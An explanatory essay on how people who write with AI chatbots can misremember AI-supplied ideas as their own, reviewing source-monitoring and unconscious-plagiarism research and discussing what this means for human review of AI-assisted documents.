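# Source confusion in human-AI co-writing and what it means for human oversight

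## The question and the terms it needs

Source confusion means assigning a remembered idea or text to the wrong source. For example, people who write with AI systems can come to think of a chatbot's idea as their own. Psychologists have long studied this error among people who develop ideas together, and researchers have begun to look for it in people who work with AI. The error matters for credit and honest disclosure, and also for safety. Many uses of AI rely on a human author to catch the system's mistakes, and an author who has forgotten that an idea came from an AI may not check it as they would an AI's idea.

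### An analyst and an empty-homes tax

Suppose a policy analyst has to recommend how her city should reduce the number of empty homes. She asks a chatbot for options, and its list includes a tax whose rate rises with every year a home stays vacant. She likes the idea, closes the chat and writes two pages on it in her own words, with an example from a street she knows. A month later, a colleague asks why the rate should rise. She says she got the idea from looking at how long the worst cases had stood empty, and she believes this. She then rereads the paper and signs it off for the council.

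The proposal lets an owner avoid the higher rates by transferring the house to a cousin, because the city's register restarts the count whenever a home changes owners. The chatbot had no information about the register. The analyst did, but never connected it to the proposal.

For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people straight after each had written an opinion piece about social media with an assistant that suggested sentences as they typed. Writers reworded the suggestions to sound like themselves and tied them to their own experience, but often kept the underlying idea. "It's the same ideas, but just written differently," one participant said. Another said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the suggestions. Participants still felt in control because they could always reject or change the text. The interviewers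 replayed each session on screen within minutes of its end, so the study does not show what writers would remember weeks later. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) found that a week after working with a chatbot, people often misjudged which ideas had come from it.

### What the analyst remembers, feels and signs

*Co-writing* is producing a text in which both a person and an AI system supply ideas or wording. Some researchers define it more narrowly. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) reserves "direct co-writing" for systems in which the writer and AI alternate or combine their contributions, and separates these from systems that mainly offer ideas. The wider definition is more useful for questions about memory because it includes people like the analyst, who wrote every sentence herself but got the idea from the AI. Hers is a *mixed workflow*, in which one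 source supplies the idea and the other supplies the wording.

A month later, she remembers the tax well but not where it came from. *Item memory* is recognising something one has met or worked on before, whatever its source. *Source memory* is remembering where it came from. Tanyas and Kuhlmann (2023), in *The temporal development of memory processes in source monitoring*, note that the two dissociate both in behaviour and in neuropsychological research. According to Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, people can recognise an item from fairly undifferentiated information but need more complete information to name its source. The analyst's strong sense of knowing this tax is therefore weak evidence of who thought of it.

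*Source monitoring* means judging where something one remembers came from. Her answer to the colleague is a *self-misattribution*, a source monitoring error in which a person takes as their own something that came from an AI or another person. Source confusion can also run the other way. Had she worked out the tax herself and later attributed it to the chatbot, she would have given up credit she deserved, a drawback that Zindulka and colleagues also mention. She is not lying when she presents the idea to her colleague as hers, because she believes it is. Psychologists call this *unconscious plagiarism* or *cryptomnesia*.

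*Felt ownership* is the sense that a text is "mine", whatever its actual origin. Psychologists call it "psychological ownership", and Pierce, Kostova and Dirks (2003), in *The State of Psychological Ownership*, trace it to motives such as the wish to be effective, self-identity and the need for a place to dwell. None of these is a belief about who had an idea first, so a person can feel strong ownership while remembering the source exactly. Shigeki Matsubara, a Japanese obstetrician, recalls that when a senior researcher heavily edited his drafts during his training, he was fully aware of the help but still felt that the finished paper was his. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, suspects that AI can have a stronger effect. He revises a manuscript about twenty times, and he argues that if an AI edits between rounds, an author may lose the ability to tell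 their own writing from the AI's and come to feel that "I wrote this". That would be source confusion as well as felt ownership, but Matsubara offers it as an observation without data.

*Declared authorship* is whom a person publicly names as author. The journal Nature, in a policy reproduced in UC Merced's *Nature Statement on Authorship and AI*, does not accept language models as authors, because authorship carries accountability and a model cannot bear it. The policy says writers should instead document their use of the model in the paper. Under such a rule, the analyst's byline looks the same whether or not the tax was her idea. Disclosure need not depend on memory either. If she keeps the chat log, she can forget the source and still report it correctly, and she can also remember the source and not disclose it. Zindulka and colleagues cite earlier work in which people felt little ownership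 of AI-generated text but still did not name the AI as its author.

*Responsibility* means answering for what a text claims and for what follows from it. Radu and Rocher (2026), in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, hold that researchers who use AI-generated text must remain responsible for every claim in it, and a city council would presumably expect the same of its analyst. She is responsible for the text because she signed it, and she is no less responsible if she forgets the chat.

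*Critical review* means checking a text for errors, bad arguments and bias before accepting it. *Human oversight* is any arrangement that relies on a person to notice and correct an AI system's errors. The city has human oversight in this sense once its rules require an analyst to sign off AI-assisted papers, but critical review happens only if she uses the half hour before signing to check the paper for these problems.

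Self-misattribution does not necessarily spoil that half hour. Some people are harder on their own drafts than on anyone else's, and such an analyst might find the hole in the register because she thinks the tax is her own idea and does not want to look foolish. Another analyst might remember the chat in detail but barely check the tax because she trusts chatbots. This would be *over-trust in AI*, which means accepting an AI output with too little checking while knowing that it came from an AI. A reader of the signed paper could not tell which analyst wrote it.

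### From a wrong memory to a missed error

The worry about oversight can still be a good one, but it needs several claims to hold together:

1. People sometimes take AI-supplied ideas for their own.
2. People check what they think is theirs less strictly than what they think is an AI's.
3. Some human oversight relies on the author's own check.
4. So source confusion weakens that oversight.

Premise 1 is about memory, so an experiment can test it directly by recording who supplied each idea, letting some time pass, and then asking the writers which ideas were theirs and which were the chatbot's. Asking whether an idea feels like theirs would measure felt ownership instead. A good test also separates writers who remember the source from those who guess correctly, and it counts errors in both directions. If writers credited the chatbot with their own ideas as often as they claimed the chatbot's,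 premise 1 would still be true, since it requires only that the confusion happen "sometimes". But the case for concern would be weaker, because writers might give extra scrutiny to the ideas they wrongly attributed to the AI.

Premise 2 is about behaviour, and it is the least supported part of the argument. The best experiment would plant the same error in the same text, vary only whether readers believe the text is their own or an AI's, and count how many catch the error. Evidence that people are easier on their own arguments than on a stranger's would help only in part, since they may go easy on an AI's arguments too. Ideally, readers would believe the text was theirs because they had really forgotten where it came from. An experimenter can create that belief with a label, but a person who reads "you wrote this" above an unfamiliar paragraph is in a different position from the analyst.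 Zindulka and colleagues suggest that writers who misremember AI content as their own might treat a document as more reliable than it is, but they did not test this. They asked participants where ideas and sentences came from and did not ask them to look for mistakes.

Testing premise 3 requires different evidence. Laws, policies and contracts show who is supposed to check the text, and studies of actual workplaces show whether anyone else does. Nature's policy illustrates why both matter. It holds human authors accountable, but a journal's editors and peer reviewers also check the work, whereas the analyst's council may have no second reader.

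A little arithmetic shows how the premises depend on one another. Take an AI-supplied idea that contains an error. Let *m* be the chance that the author, at the moment of checking, takes the idea for her own. Let *a* be the chance that she catches the error if she believes the idea is the AI's, and *s* the chance that she catches it if she believes the idea is hers. Compared with an author who never confuses sources, her chance of catching the error falls by

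*m* × (*a* − *s*).

With invented values of 0.4 for *m*, 0.5 for *a* and 0.3 for *s*, the fall is 0.08, or eight more missed errors in every hundred. If *a* and *s* are equal, the fall is zero however bad her memory is. If she is stricter with her own work, the bracket turns negative and forgetting the source actually helps. So even overwhelming evidence for premise 1 would establish nothing about oversight without some evidence on the difference between *a* and *s*. (The sum assumes that the ideas people misremember are otherwise no harder to check than the ones they remember.)

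Timing also matters, because *m* refers to the moment of the check. An analyst who signs off the same afternoon as the chat has had little time to forget it. If a colleague downstream knows about the register and notices the gap, the analyst's mistake does the city no harm.

### When neither the writer nor the AI can name the source

Even with perfect memory, the analyst could trace the rising tax only as far as the chatbot. An economist may have proposed it long before it appeared in her chat window, and the chatbot may be unable to identify that economist. Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Provenance Problem*, describe this separate loss with an invented case. Some scholars give a language model fragments of an argument and get back a paragraph that seems to be just what they were trying to say. They edit it lightly and put it in their essay. Its sequence of ideas closely follows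 an obscure paper, Smith (1975), which was in the model's training data. The scholars do not cite Smith because they have never read the paper and do not know of it. This differs from cryptomnesia, in which a writer has forgotten a source they once knew.

How easily the idea can be traced to its source depends on how it reached the text. If the scholars had pasted Smith's article into the chat, their failure to cite it would be plain carelessness. If the system had found the article through a live search, the idea could be traced back to it, at least in principle. Tracing is hardest when the idea comes from the model's training. Even the causal link is then uncertain, because one obscure article has only a slight effect on a model, and the model might have produced the same paragraph if Smith had never written the article.

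Earp and colleagues consider scholars who disclose their AI use in full by publishing every prompt, the raw output and their own edits. These scholars no longer take credit for an idea they did not have, but Smith still gets none. The same can happen through a human intermediary, such as a senior colleague who read Smith decades ago, forgot her and passed the idea on. That colleague can take some of the blame, but a language model cannot. Earp and colleagues place the case in what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where a harm occurs and no agent can answer for part of it.

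Their paper drew objections. Berry (2025), in *Provenance Anxiety*, replies that complete attribution was never possible, since scholars have always assembled their "own" ideas from half-remembered reading and conversation, and that language models merely make this visible. 4gravitons' blog post *Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance* (2025) argues that academics use citations to record who published first and make almost no effort to record where a writer got an idea. Its example is Yang-Mills theory in physics. Wolfgang Pauli seems to have had the idea earlier and done most of the key calculations, and there is evidence that Yang knew of this, but Pauli did not publish, and the theory is named after Yang and Mills, who did.

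Both replies have force on the question of credit, but a smaller point from Earp and colleagues matters more for oversight. They imagine that a later paper, García (1978), found a subtle error in Smith's argument, and that Müller (1981) repaired it. A writer who gets Smith's idea without Smith's name also misses García's objection. Similarly, if another city once tried the rising tax and owners responded by transferring deeds within their families, the analyst would need the proposal's history to learn of it, and the chatbot's list didn't include that history. Berry's observation that attribution was always incomplete does not reduce this problem. The norm that 4gravitons describes might, because a writer who has to establish who published an idea first must search the literature, and can find García there whether or not Smith's paper influenced the model. The analyst could run such a search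 without remembering the chat.

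## How memory decides where an idea came from

When the colleague asks why the tax rate should rise, the analyst cannot look up the idea's origin in her memory the way she could look up a file's author. The central claim of the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out in *Source Monitoring*, is that memories carry no label of origin. People infer a source from the other things they remember, sometimes wrongly.

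### How people infer a source

Johnson and Mitchell describe the process in an encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring*. An event has many features, such as the people present, the place, the colours, the emotions and what the person was thinking. Memory keeps some of these features, and a few or many of them come back later. The person then compares what came back with what they expect memories from different sources to be like. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and concludes that it was on the radio.

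The features that help people judge where an idea came from include perceptual detail, time and place, feeling, and traces of mental work. Someone who reasoned their way to an idea may remember some of the reasoning, including the options they rejected. No single feature is enough to identify the source, because memories from different sources can have similar features. For example, people remember some dreams more vividly than some waking events.

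People also infer where an idea came from by judging which source is plausible. According to *Source memory for advertisements*, someone may decide, without remembering the occasion, that they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. This is reliable only when sources behave as expected. The analyst works on housing, so a housing proposal seems like something she would have thought of.

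People make most source judgments quickly and without deliberation, but they can slow down, search for more detail and reason about what they find. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that day. People are more likely to make this effort when a mistake would have serious consequences. They make more errors when they judge in a hurry, while distracted or from weak evidence, and when they were distracted or absorbed in their own feelings during the original event.

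How carefully people judge where an idea came from depends on the consequences of naming the wrong source, so high stakes for the document do not guarantee a careful judgment. The analyst may be anxious to get the policy right and still never ask herself who thought of it. When her colleague asks, a quick answer is enough for an office conversation. If that answer is wrong, it may not feel wrong to her, because correct and mistaken attributions come from the same process. Zindulka and colleagues note that people's confidence in a source judgment is only weakly related to its accuracy.

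### Telling one's own thoughts from what one saw or heard

*Reality monitoring* is the kind of source monitoring that separates what a person thought or imagined from what they perceived. Johnson and Mitchell describe a 1973 experiment in which people heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor. Many later remembered hearing that he had broken it. They had made an obvious inference and later remembered it as something they had heard. The analyst makes the opposite error, because she read about the tax but remembers it as her own idea.

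On average, memories of perceived things contain more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while memories of thoughts contain more traces of mental work. The difference shrinks when the thought resembles the perception. Garrison and colleagues cite an experiment in which people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were more likely to claim to have heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice rather than their own. Other memories also affect these judgments. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people more often claimed to have seen an object they had only imagined if it looked like something they had seen or was related to it in meaning. Each further resemblance to a perceived object raised the error rate.

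A chatbot that writes in the user's style reverses the experiment with the speaker's voice, because its words come from outside but sound like the user's own. The same reasoning suggests that people would mistake such words for their own thoughts more often, although these experiments measured only the opposite error.

Garrison and colleagues gave 45 young adults familiar pairs of words such as "bacon and eggs". In some pairs the second word was missing, and participants had to supply it. They then said the pair aloud or silently to themselves. In a short test afterwards, they judged whether each second word was one they had perceived, one they had supplied or a new one. They judged the source less accurately when they had heard the pairs through headphones than when they had read them on a screen. The researchers had expected this, because saying a word in one's head is more like hearing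 it than reading it. Participants were also less accurate after speaking silently than after speaking aloud. They mistook words they had supplied for words they had perceived more often than the reverse, which is a reason not to assume that people claim everything as their own by default.

### Why producing something helps memory and can confuse its source

People usually remember what they produce better than what they only read, which psychologists call the *generation effect*. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, established it using word pairs. One group of students saw a word, the first letter of a second word, and a rule linking the two, such as "rapid", "f" and "synonym", and had to produce "fast". Another group read both words. Both groups said the words aloud, so they differed only in whether they had to come up with the second word. Those who produced the words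 later recognised more of them and were more confident in their answers.

In a later experiment with rhyming words, producing a word helped students remember that word but not the one that had prompted it. If the same holds for writing, a person who turns a chatbot's suggestion into her own paragraph may remember the paragraph well but the suggestion no better than if she had only read it. Writing a paragraph is very different from producing rhymes from index cards, though. Slamecka and Graf also found a benefit for the prompting words in a different kind of test, in which people recalled words from cues.

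Producing something can still help people remember its source. When Slamecka and Graf had 12 students produce some words and read others, the students correctly said which they had done for 74 per cent of the words they recognised, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Garrison and colleagues also cite evidence that people tell their own words from others' more accurately when producing them took more mental work. That work leaves a trace in memory that helps people identify their own ideas, as long as ideas from other sources don't have the same trace.

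People can mistake someone else's ideas for their own when those ideas also carry the kind of trace they associate with their own thinking. In *Monitoring Source in an Unconscious Plagiarism Paradigm* (Landau and Marsh, 1997), participants solved a puzzle task with a partner and later tried to recall their own solutions. Participants claimed more of the partner's solutions when the two sources were harder to tell apart. Zindulka and colleagues cite this work for the broader claim that producing material can impair source memory when one's own material closely resembles someone else's. The finding itself concerns resemblance, but the framework also explains the effect of working on another person's idea. That work makes the idea easier to remember, but it also adds the kind of trace people associate with their own thinking, so their best clue to the source becomes less informative.

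### Why ease can feel like authorship

*Fluency* is the ease with which a person takes something in or brings it to mind. People use it as a clue to what they have experienced before, often without noticing. Huang and Shanks (2021), in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, describe an experiment in which people saw some words and heard others, then tried to identify words that flashed up briefly. When they identified a word, they were more likely to say they had seen it before, whether they had seen it, heard it or not encountered it at all.

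Zindulka and colleagues go further and suggest that people take fluency as evidence that they produced something, so a language model's smooth prose may create "particularly compelling illusions of authorship". The flashed-word results do not show this, because participants took ease as a sign that they had seen a word, not that they had thought of it. A text might also be easy to process for reasons other than smooth prose, such as a familiar topic.

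There is better evidence for a sequence in which effort gives way to ease. Preston and Wegner (2007), in *The Eureka Error*, argue that people solving a problem usually feel strain that lifts when the answer comes. To imitate this feeling, they had students take turns with a partner at solving anagrams on a computer while squeezing a handgrip at certain moments. After a few seconds the solution appeared on the screen. In a surprise memory test, students claimed to have solved 10.5 per cent of their partner's anagrams if they had squeezed during the problem and let go when the solution appeared. Ease alone did not produce the effect, as the figure was 6.2 per cent if they had not squeezed at all. It was lower still if they had squeezed throughout or only during the solution.

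A second experiment replaced the handgrip with a pale, hard-to-read font and found the same pattern, with smaller differences. The effect disappeared when students had to name the font's colour after every anagram. A general warning at the start reduced false claims overall, but the difference between the sequences remained.

Preston and Wegner reject source confusion as the explanation, using the term to mean that people were too distracted by squeezing to notice whose turn it was. Distraction should have caused the most errors when people squeezed while the solution was on the screen, but it did not. Their result still fits the wider form of the framework, because effort is a trace of mental work and the students took it as a sign of their own thinking. By the same reasoning, a writer who struggles with a paragraph for twenty minutes, gives up and gets a good answer from a chatbot in seconds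 should be more likely to claim that answer later than one she asked for before trying. This prediction needs its own test, because the anagram tests involved single words and came only minutes after the task.

### What an AI suggestion leaves in memory

A colleague's idea usually comes with details that identify its source, such as a voice, a face, a meeting room and perhaps the writer's emotional reaction to hearing it. A suggestion from an AI system often comes with far fewer. It appears as text on the same screen where the writer does her other work, and if she accepts it, it takes on the font of the sentences around it. Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini (1999) found in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* that perceptual similarity, distraction and the setting in which people recall responses affect how readily they take others' responses for their own.

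Time and place may not help much either, since the writer gets the suggestion at her usual desk in the middle of her own writing session. It is harder to predict whether her feelings would help. Surprise at a chatbot's clever answer might help her remember that the idea wasn't hers, but her pleasure at finally having a good paragraph would be much the same whoever wrote it.

The traces of mental work are probably the most misleading. A writer who uses a chatbot does real work when she decides what to ask, words the prompt, rejects four options and keeps one. The answer to her question also tends to fit what she was already thinking about, so it can seem like her own thought. Later she may remember working on the problem and wrongly conclude that the solution came from that work.

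Slow, careful checking could correct this if she had something to check against. Garrison and colleagues mention a train ticket, or the report of someone else who was present, as evidence that can change a person's mind about a memory. A human co-author would object if she claimed their idea. But as Zindulka and colleagues point out, an AI collaborator keeps no independent notes or memory of its contribution beyond what the system records, so nobody will contradict her unless she has kept a log and opens it.

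### Which ways of working should confuse writers most

Rewriting an AI's idea in one's own words should produce the most self-misattribution. It replaces the original wording and any distinctive style with sentences that the writer remembers composing. The writer can then mistake an accurate memory of writing the sentences for evidence of having had the idea. The analyst added an example from a street she knows, so her memory of the tax now includes a real place that the chatbot never mentioned. *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* supports this prediction with two studies of human partners, in which improving earlier ideas doubled the rate at which people claimed others' ideas as their own a week later.

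Some invented numbers show how much a once-reliable clue can lose. Suppose a writer remembers composing the text for 90 per cent of her own ideas, but for only 10 per cent of the AI ideas she pastes in. The memory of composing is then a strong clue, because it is

0.9 / 0.1 = 9

times as common for her own ideas as for the AI's. If she starts rewriting every AI idea herself, the second figure also rises to 90 per cent, and the ratio falls to 1. The memory now reveals nothing about who had the idea. If she nevertheless keeps to her old rule, "I remember writing it, so it was mine", she will claim 90 of every hundred AI ideas where she used to claim ten.

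Pasting a distinctive passage unchanged should confuse a writer least. She did little work on it, the wording may still look foreign when she rereads it, and she may remember copying it. A bland sentence pasted the same way would be easier to mistake for her own. Accepting short suggestions while typing probably falls between pasting and rewriting. The writer composes less than she would if she rewrote an idea, but the suggestions appear in her document and her sentences continue from them, so little in their appearance or location distinguishes them from her own writing.

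When the writer has the idea and the AI supplies the wording, the same cues should push her toward the opposite mistake. She rereads a polished paragraph, remembers asking for it, and may credit the chatbot with an idea she had before she opened the chat.

### Reasons to expect less confusion

Other findings suggest that writers will often be able to tell their own ideas from the AI's. Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, found that college students in small groups could tell their own contributions from another person's more easily than they could tell two other people's contributions apart. This suggests that the analyst is more likely to confuse the chatbot's ideas with those of a colleague or a newspaper article than with her own.

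When memory for the source is weak, people also tend to assume that an idea came from someone else. They expect to remember thinking of their own ideas, so when they don't, they conclude that "it had to be you". Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, found that people recalling a past session credited their own ideas to a partner more often than they claimed the partner's. A writer might therefore correctly credit a half-forgotten suggestion to the AI. This tendency should do much more to keep writers from claiming suggestions they only read than ones they rewrote, because they remember working on the ones they rewrote.

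A recognisable style could also help a writer infer that a chatbot wrote a phrase in her document, but people are generally close to chance at identifying AI-generated text, according to evidence cited by Zindulka and colleagues. This is especially true of those who do not use such systems regularly. People also overestimate their ability when they believe that AI writing has obvious quirks. A frequent user might do better with a chatbot she knows well. Even then, style could help her identify the source of a pasted paragraph but not of an idea she has put into her own words, because style belongs to the wording.

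Using a chat window should also help a writer remember which ideas came from the AI. She leaves her document, types a question, waits and reads a reply, which gives her more to remember than a suggestion that appears at the cursor. How much this helps is uncertain. Zindulka and colleagues put their chatbot in a sidebar next to the text fields, and participants still had the most trouble identifying the origin of AI ideas that they had written up themselves. A separate application might be easier to remember than a sidebar.

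A memorable chat window would help the writer only when she tries to remember which ideas were hers. Landau and Marsh also asked participants to come up with new solutions, and found that making the two sources easier or harder to distinguish did not affect how often participants offered an old solution as a new one. They explain that people apply looser standards when producing ideas and rely on cruder information, such as whether a solution feels familiar. If a rising tax comes to mind when the analyst drafts a policy on derelict shops next year, she may take it for a new idea without asking herself where it came from.

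## Unconscious plagiarism in the laboratory

The analyst can wrongly remember the tax as her own idea, or she can propose it as a new idea when she turns to derelict shops. Psychologists have measured both mistakes since 1989, when Alan Brown and Dana Murphy of Southern Methodist University published the first experiments on unconscious plagiarism. Most later researchers have used a version of their procedure.

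### Brown and Murphy's procedure

Groups of four students took turns naming members of a category, such as sports, musical instruments or four-legged animals. In the *recall-own* task, each student then tried to list only the examples they had named themselves. Finally, in the *generate-new* task, each student had to think of further examples that nobody in the group had given. The experimenters knew who had said what, so they could count every answer that came from someone else.

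Summaries of the results give very different figures because some count the students who plagiarised and others count the plagiarised answers. The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014) quotes the psychologist Ronald Kellogg, who reports that 75 per cent of the students plagiarised at least once in the recall-own task and 70 per cent did so in the generate-new task. Hot Air's *The accidental plagiarist in all of us* (2016) puts plagiarised answers at 7 to 9 per cent of the total, and Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) gives a range of 3 to 9 per cent.

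The figures are compatible. If a student gives 16 answers, and each has an 8 per cent chance of being someone else's regardless of the others, the chance of at least one such answer is

1 − 0.92¹⁶ ≈ 0.74.

The share of people who unknowingly plagiarize at least once therefore depends heavily on how many answers each person gives. A writer who uses dozens of AI suggestions may well misremember the source of at least one, even if her memory for any single suggestion is good.

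Nearly all the examples that students plagiarised came from someone else rather than from their own earlier answers, most often from the person who had spoken just before them. Elliman (2009), in *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism*, suggests that people waiting for their turn are preparing their own answer, so they take in the idea without properly registering who said it. A writer who is composing her next sentence when an AI suggestion appears is in a similar position.

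One objection to these early figures is that Brown and Murphy required students to recall as many examples as they had originally given. Anyone who could remember only three out of four had to fill the last space, perhaps with an answer they knew to be a classmate's. Hollins and colleagues removed that pressure by giving people a blank sheet and no quota. A day after pairs of participants had named members of categories, 5.7 per cent of the answers they listed as their own were their partner's, and a further 3 per cent were ones neither person had given. After a week, the partner's share had risen to 13.4 per cent.

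### A computer partner and a longer delay

Marsh and Bower (1993), in *Eliciting cryptomnesia*, replaced the other students with a computer. Participants took turns with the "computer partner" to find words in four word-search puzzles, then tried to recall the words they had found and to find new ones. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students, giving the partner's words about 32 per cent of the time when recalling their own and up to 28 per cent of the time when searching for new ones. Many who did so also ticked a box saying they were "positive" the partner had not given the answer.

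Because Marsh and Bower changed the task as well as the partner, their comparison cannot show that people claim a machine's contributions more readily than a person's. The computer's contributions were also single words from a puzzle both players were working on, so little about them indicated who had found them.

Rates of unconscious plagiarism depended on how long participants waited before the test and on how thoroughly they had processed the words at the start. Brown and Halliday studied the effect of delay in 1991, and Hollins and colleagues later investigated why it matters. They asked people to write down everything that came to mind, in one column if it fitted the task and in another if it did not. A day after the session, participants recalling their own answers wrote down about 35 of their partner's on average and mistook fewer than 3 of them for their own. After a week, they wrote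 down about 29 and mistook 8. Although fewer of their partner's answers came to mind after a week, participants were much worse at rejecting them, and the share they accepted as their own rose from about 8 to 29 per cent.

Marsh and Bower explained their results with a model in which each memory has a single strength. People's own ideas are strongest on average, a partner's are weaker and new ideas are weakest. A person treats an idea as old if its strength passes one threshold, and as their own if it passes a second, higher one. Marsh and Landau (1995) found some support for this model. Participants decided whether strings of letters were words, and they responded faster to words they later plagiarised, which suggests that their memories of those words were stronger.

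Elliman describes a further test of the model, in which participants who produced their own solutions first and saw the computer's 20 minutes later plagiarised more than those who saw the computer's first. Under the model, this happened because their own solutions had had longer to fade from memory. If the result carries over to writing, someone who lists her own ideas before she opens a chatbot may later find it harder to tell them from the chatbot's.

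On this model, anything that strengthens the memory of another person's idea should make people more likely to claim it as their own. Picturing the idea vividly should therefore lead to as much plagiarism as adding to it.

### Improving an idea and imagining it

Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, asked groups to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. Participants then suggested improvements to a quarter of the group's ideas, pictured and rated another quarter, heard a third quarter again, and did nothing further with the rest. A week later, they tried to recall their own ideas and to think of new ones.

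Improving ideas and imagining them helped people recall their own ideas equally well, but only improving led people to claim more of other people's ideas as their own. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark report that a single round of improvement can triple the usual level of plagiarism. In a later experiment, two rounds produced up to 13 times as many plagiarised ideas.

According to Elliman, when Stark and colleagues offered a financial reward for avoiding plagiarism, 75 per cent of participants still made at least one error in the recall-own task, 92 per cent did so in the generate-new task, and nobody earned the reward. Errors also persisted when Stark and Perfect (2007) had people judge the source of each idea instead of recalling their own. Participants claimed as their own 8.8 per cent of other people's ideas that they had improved, compared with 3.3 per cent of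 those they had imagined and 3.1 per cent of those they had only encountered again.

Improving an idea adds detail and may make it seem better, so the researchers tested whether either change explains the plagiarism. To test the effect of detail, they had people imagine ideas that someone else had already improved, and this did not increase plagiarism. To test the effect of perceived quality, they told participants in another experiment that judges had rated the ideas, although the ratings were arbitrary. The number of improvements predicted how often people later claimed an idea as their own in the recall-own task, but the idea's rating did not.

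Personal relevance was another possible explanation. Someone who improves the idea of using a brick as a doorstop may picture the brick in their own home, painted to their taste, and later conclude that such a personal idea must have been theirs. To test this, Perfect and Stark asked students to improve some ideas for their own use and others for use by someone aged 65 or over. They ran the experiment once with uses for objects and once with proposals for improving the students' course, university facilities, city centre and student life. This table shows what share of the ideas students listed as their own a week later were other people's.

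| What students had done with the ideas | Uses for objects | Proposals for student life |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 15.6% | 26.8% |
| Imagined them | 15.6% | 21.7% |
| Improved them for themselves | 36.6% | 41.5% |
| Improved them for an older adult | 36.2% | 41.1% |

Improving an idea roughly doubled plagiarism in most of these comparisons, and whom people improved it for made almost no difference. Perfect and Stark conclude that people make this mistake because improving an idea involves the same kind of mental work as coming up with one. Gingerich and Sullivan (2013), in *Claiming hidden memories as one’s own ideas*, also consider source monitoring the most plausible explanation of unconscious plagiarism.

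The percentages in the table are high partly because other people supplied three-quarters of the ideas in a group of four. In a full group, each row covers 12 ideas from other members. With uses for objects, the average student claimed 0.26 of the 12 they had done nothing with (about 2 per cent) and 1.37 of the 12 they had improved for themselves (about 11 per cent). With proposals for student life, the figures were about 5 and 13 per cent. These rates are closer to the *m* in the earlier sum, the chance that an author takes a particular AI-supplied idea for her own. They could still be too low for the analyst, because students could claim only ideas that came to mind, whereas she has the tax in front of her when she rereads her paper.

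Writing up an AI's idea often involves the kind of work these students did. The analyst took a one-line suggestion, worked out how to justify it and found an example. The results on personal relevance suggest that knowing the street mattered less than coming up with an example herself. An example from a city she had never visited might have misled her just as much. If the chatbot had supplied the example and she had only pictured the street, she would have been more like the participants who imagined someone else's improvements, and less likely to claim the tax as her own idea.

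Some writers only change an AI's wording, whereas the students added content. Elliman describes an older study that comes closer to rewording. Wicklund, Reuter and Schiffmann (1988) had people translate or summarise simple but fairly unfamiliar ideas. The more participants' work seemed to give an idea a new form, the more they claimed to have known it already. Claiming to have known an idea is different from claiming to have thought of it, but the result suggests that rewording may be enough to make an idea seem already familiar.

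### What a partner's expertise changes

People trying to think of something new make a different pattern of errors. Perfect, Field and Jones (2009), in *Source Credibility and Idea Improvement Have Independent Effects on Unconscious Plagiarism Errors*, paired each participant with an actor who posed as an expert in either health or the environment. The actor offered the same ideas in both roles. Participants then improved half of the ideas and returned a day later.

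In the generate-new task, participants plagiarised more of their partner's ideas when the ideas came from the partner's supposed field of expertise, but improving the ideas had no effect. In the recall-own task, improving the ideas increased plagiarism, but the partner's supposed expertise had no effect. This pattern, called a *double dissociation*, suggests that the two errors have at least partly separate causes.

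Bink, Marsh and colleagues (1999) had found a similar credibility effect with ideas for reducing traffic accidents. Elliman reports that participants later offered 13 per cent of the ideas as their own new solutions if they believed town planners had proposed them, but only 8 per cent if they believed students had. The difference disappeared when participants had to think of an implication of every idea as they heard it. This fits the researchers' suggestion that people normally give more thought to ideas from a credible source.

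A chatbot could lead to either error. A writer who treats it as an expert and only reads its suggestions is more at risk of presenting one as new months later, while a writer who develops a suggestion is more at risk of remembering it as her own. Developing it might also make the first error less likely, since Stark and colleagues found in one experiment that people were less likely to offer ideas as new after improving or imagining them. When the analyst turns to derelict shops, she may therefore recognise the tax from her old paper and still believe that she invented it.

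The two errors also affect oversight at different times. An author who misremembers the source of an idea in the paper she is signing could find the source in the chat log. But an idea from an earlier chat that she mistakes for a new one can appear in a document she wrote without AI, where neither she nor her editor has an obvious reason to look for a log.

### Ideas that people give away

Brown and Murphy's procedure can reveal only cases where people mistake others' ideas for their own, because nobody has to recall what the others said. This made it easy to see unconscious plagiarism as a self-serving bias, and other research seemed to support that view. When Ross and Sicoly (1979) asked people such as married couples how much each of them had contributed to shared work, the two shares often added up to more than 100%.

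Hollins and colleagues added a *recall-partner* task, in which people list only their partner's ideas. A day after naming members of categories, participants made source errors in 16.3 per cent of the answers they listed as their partner's and 5.7 per cent of those they listed as their own. After a week, the figures were 30.6 and 13.4 per cent.

People remember more of their own ideas than their partner's, so this is not evidence of generosity. More of their own ideas can end up on the partner's list, which also has fewer correct answers to outnumber them. In a smaller experiment, 19 participants recalled both people's ideas at once and sorted them into two columns. The results after a week depend on how one counts them.

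| Measure | Partner's ideas claimed | Own ideas given away |
|---|---|---|
| Average number per person | 3.15 | 3.63 |
| Share of the column they were wrongly placed in | 12.1% | 19.4% |
| Share of recalled ideas from that source | 22.1% | 17.2% |

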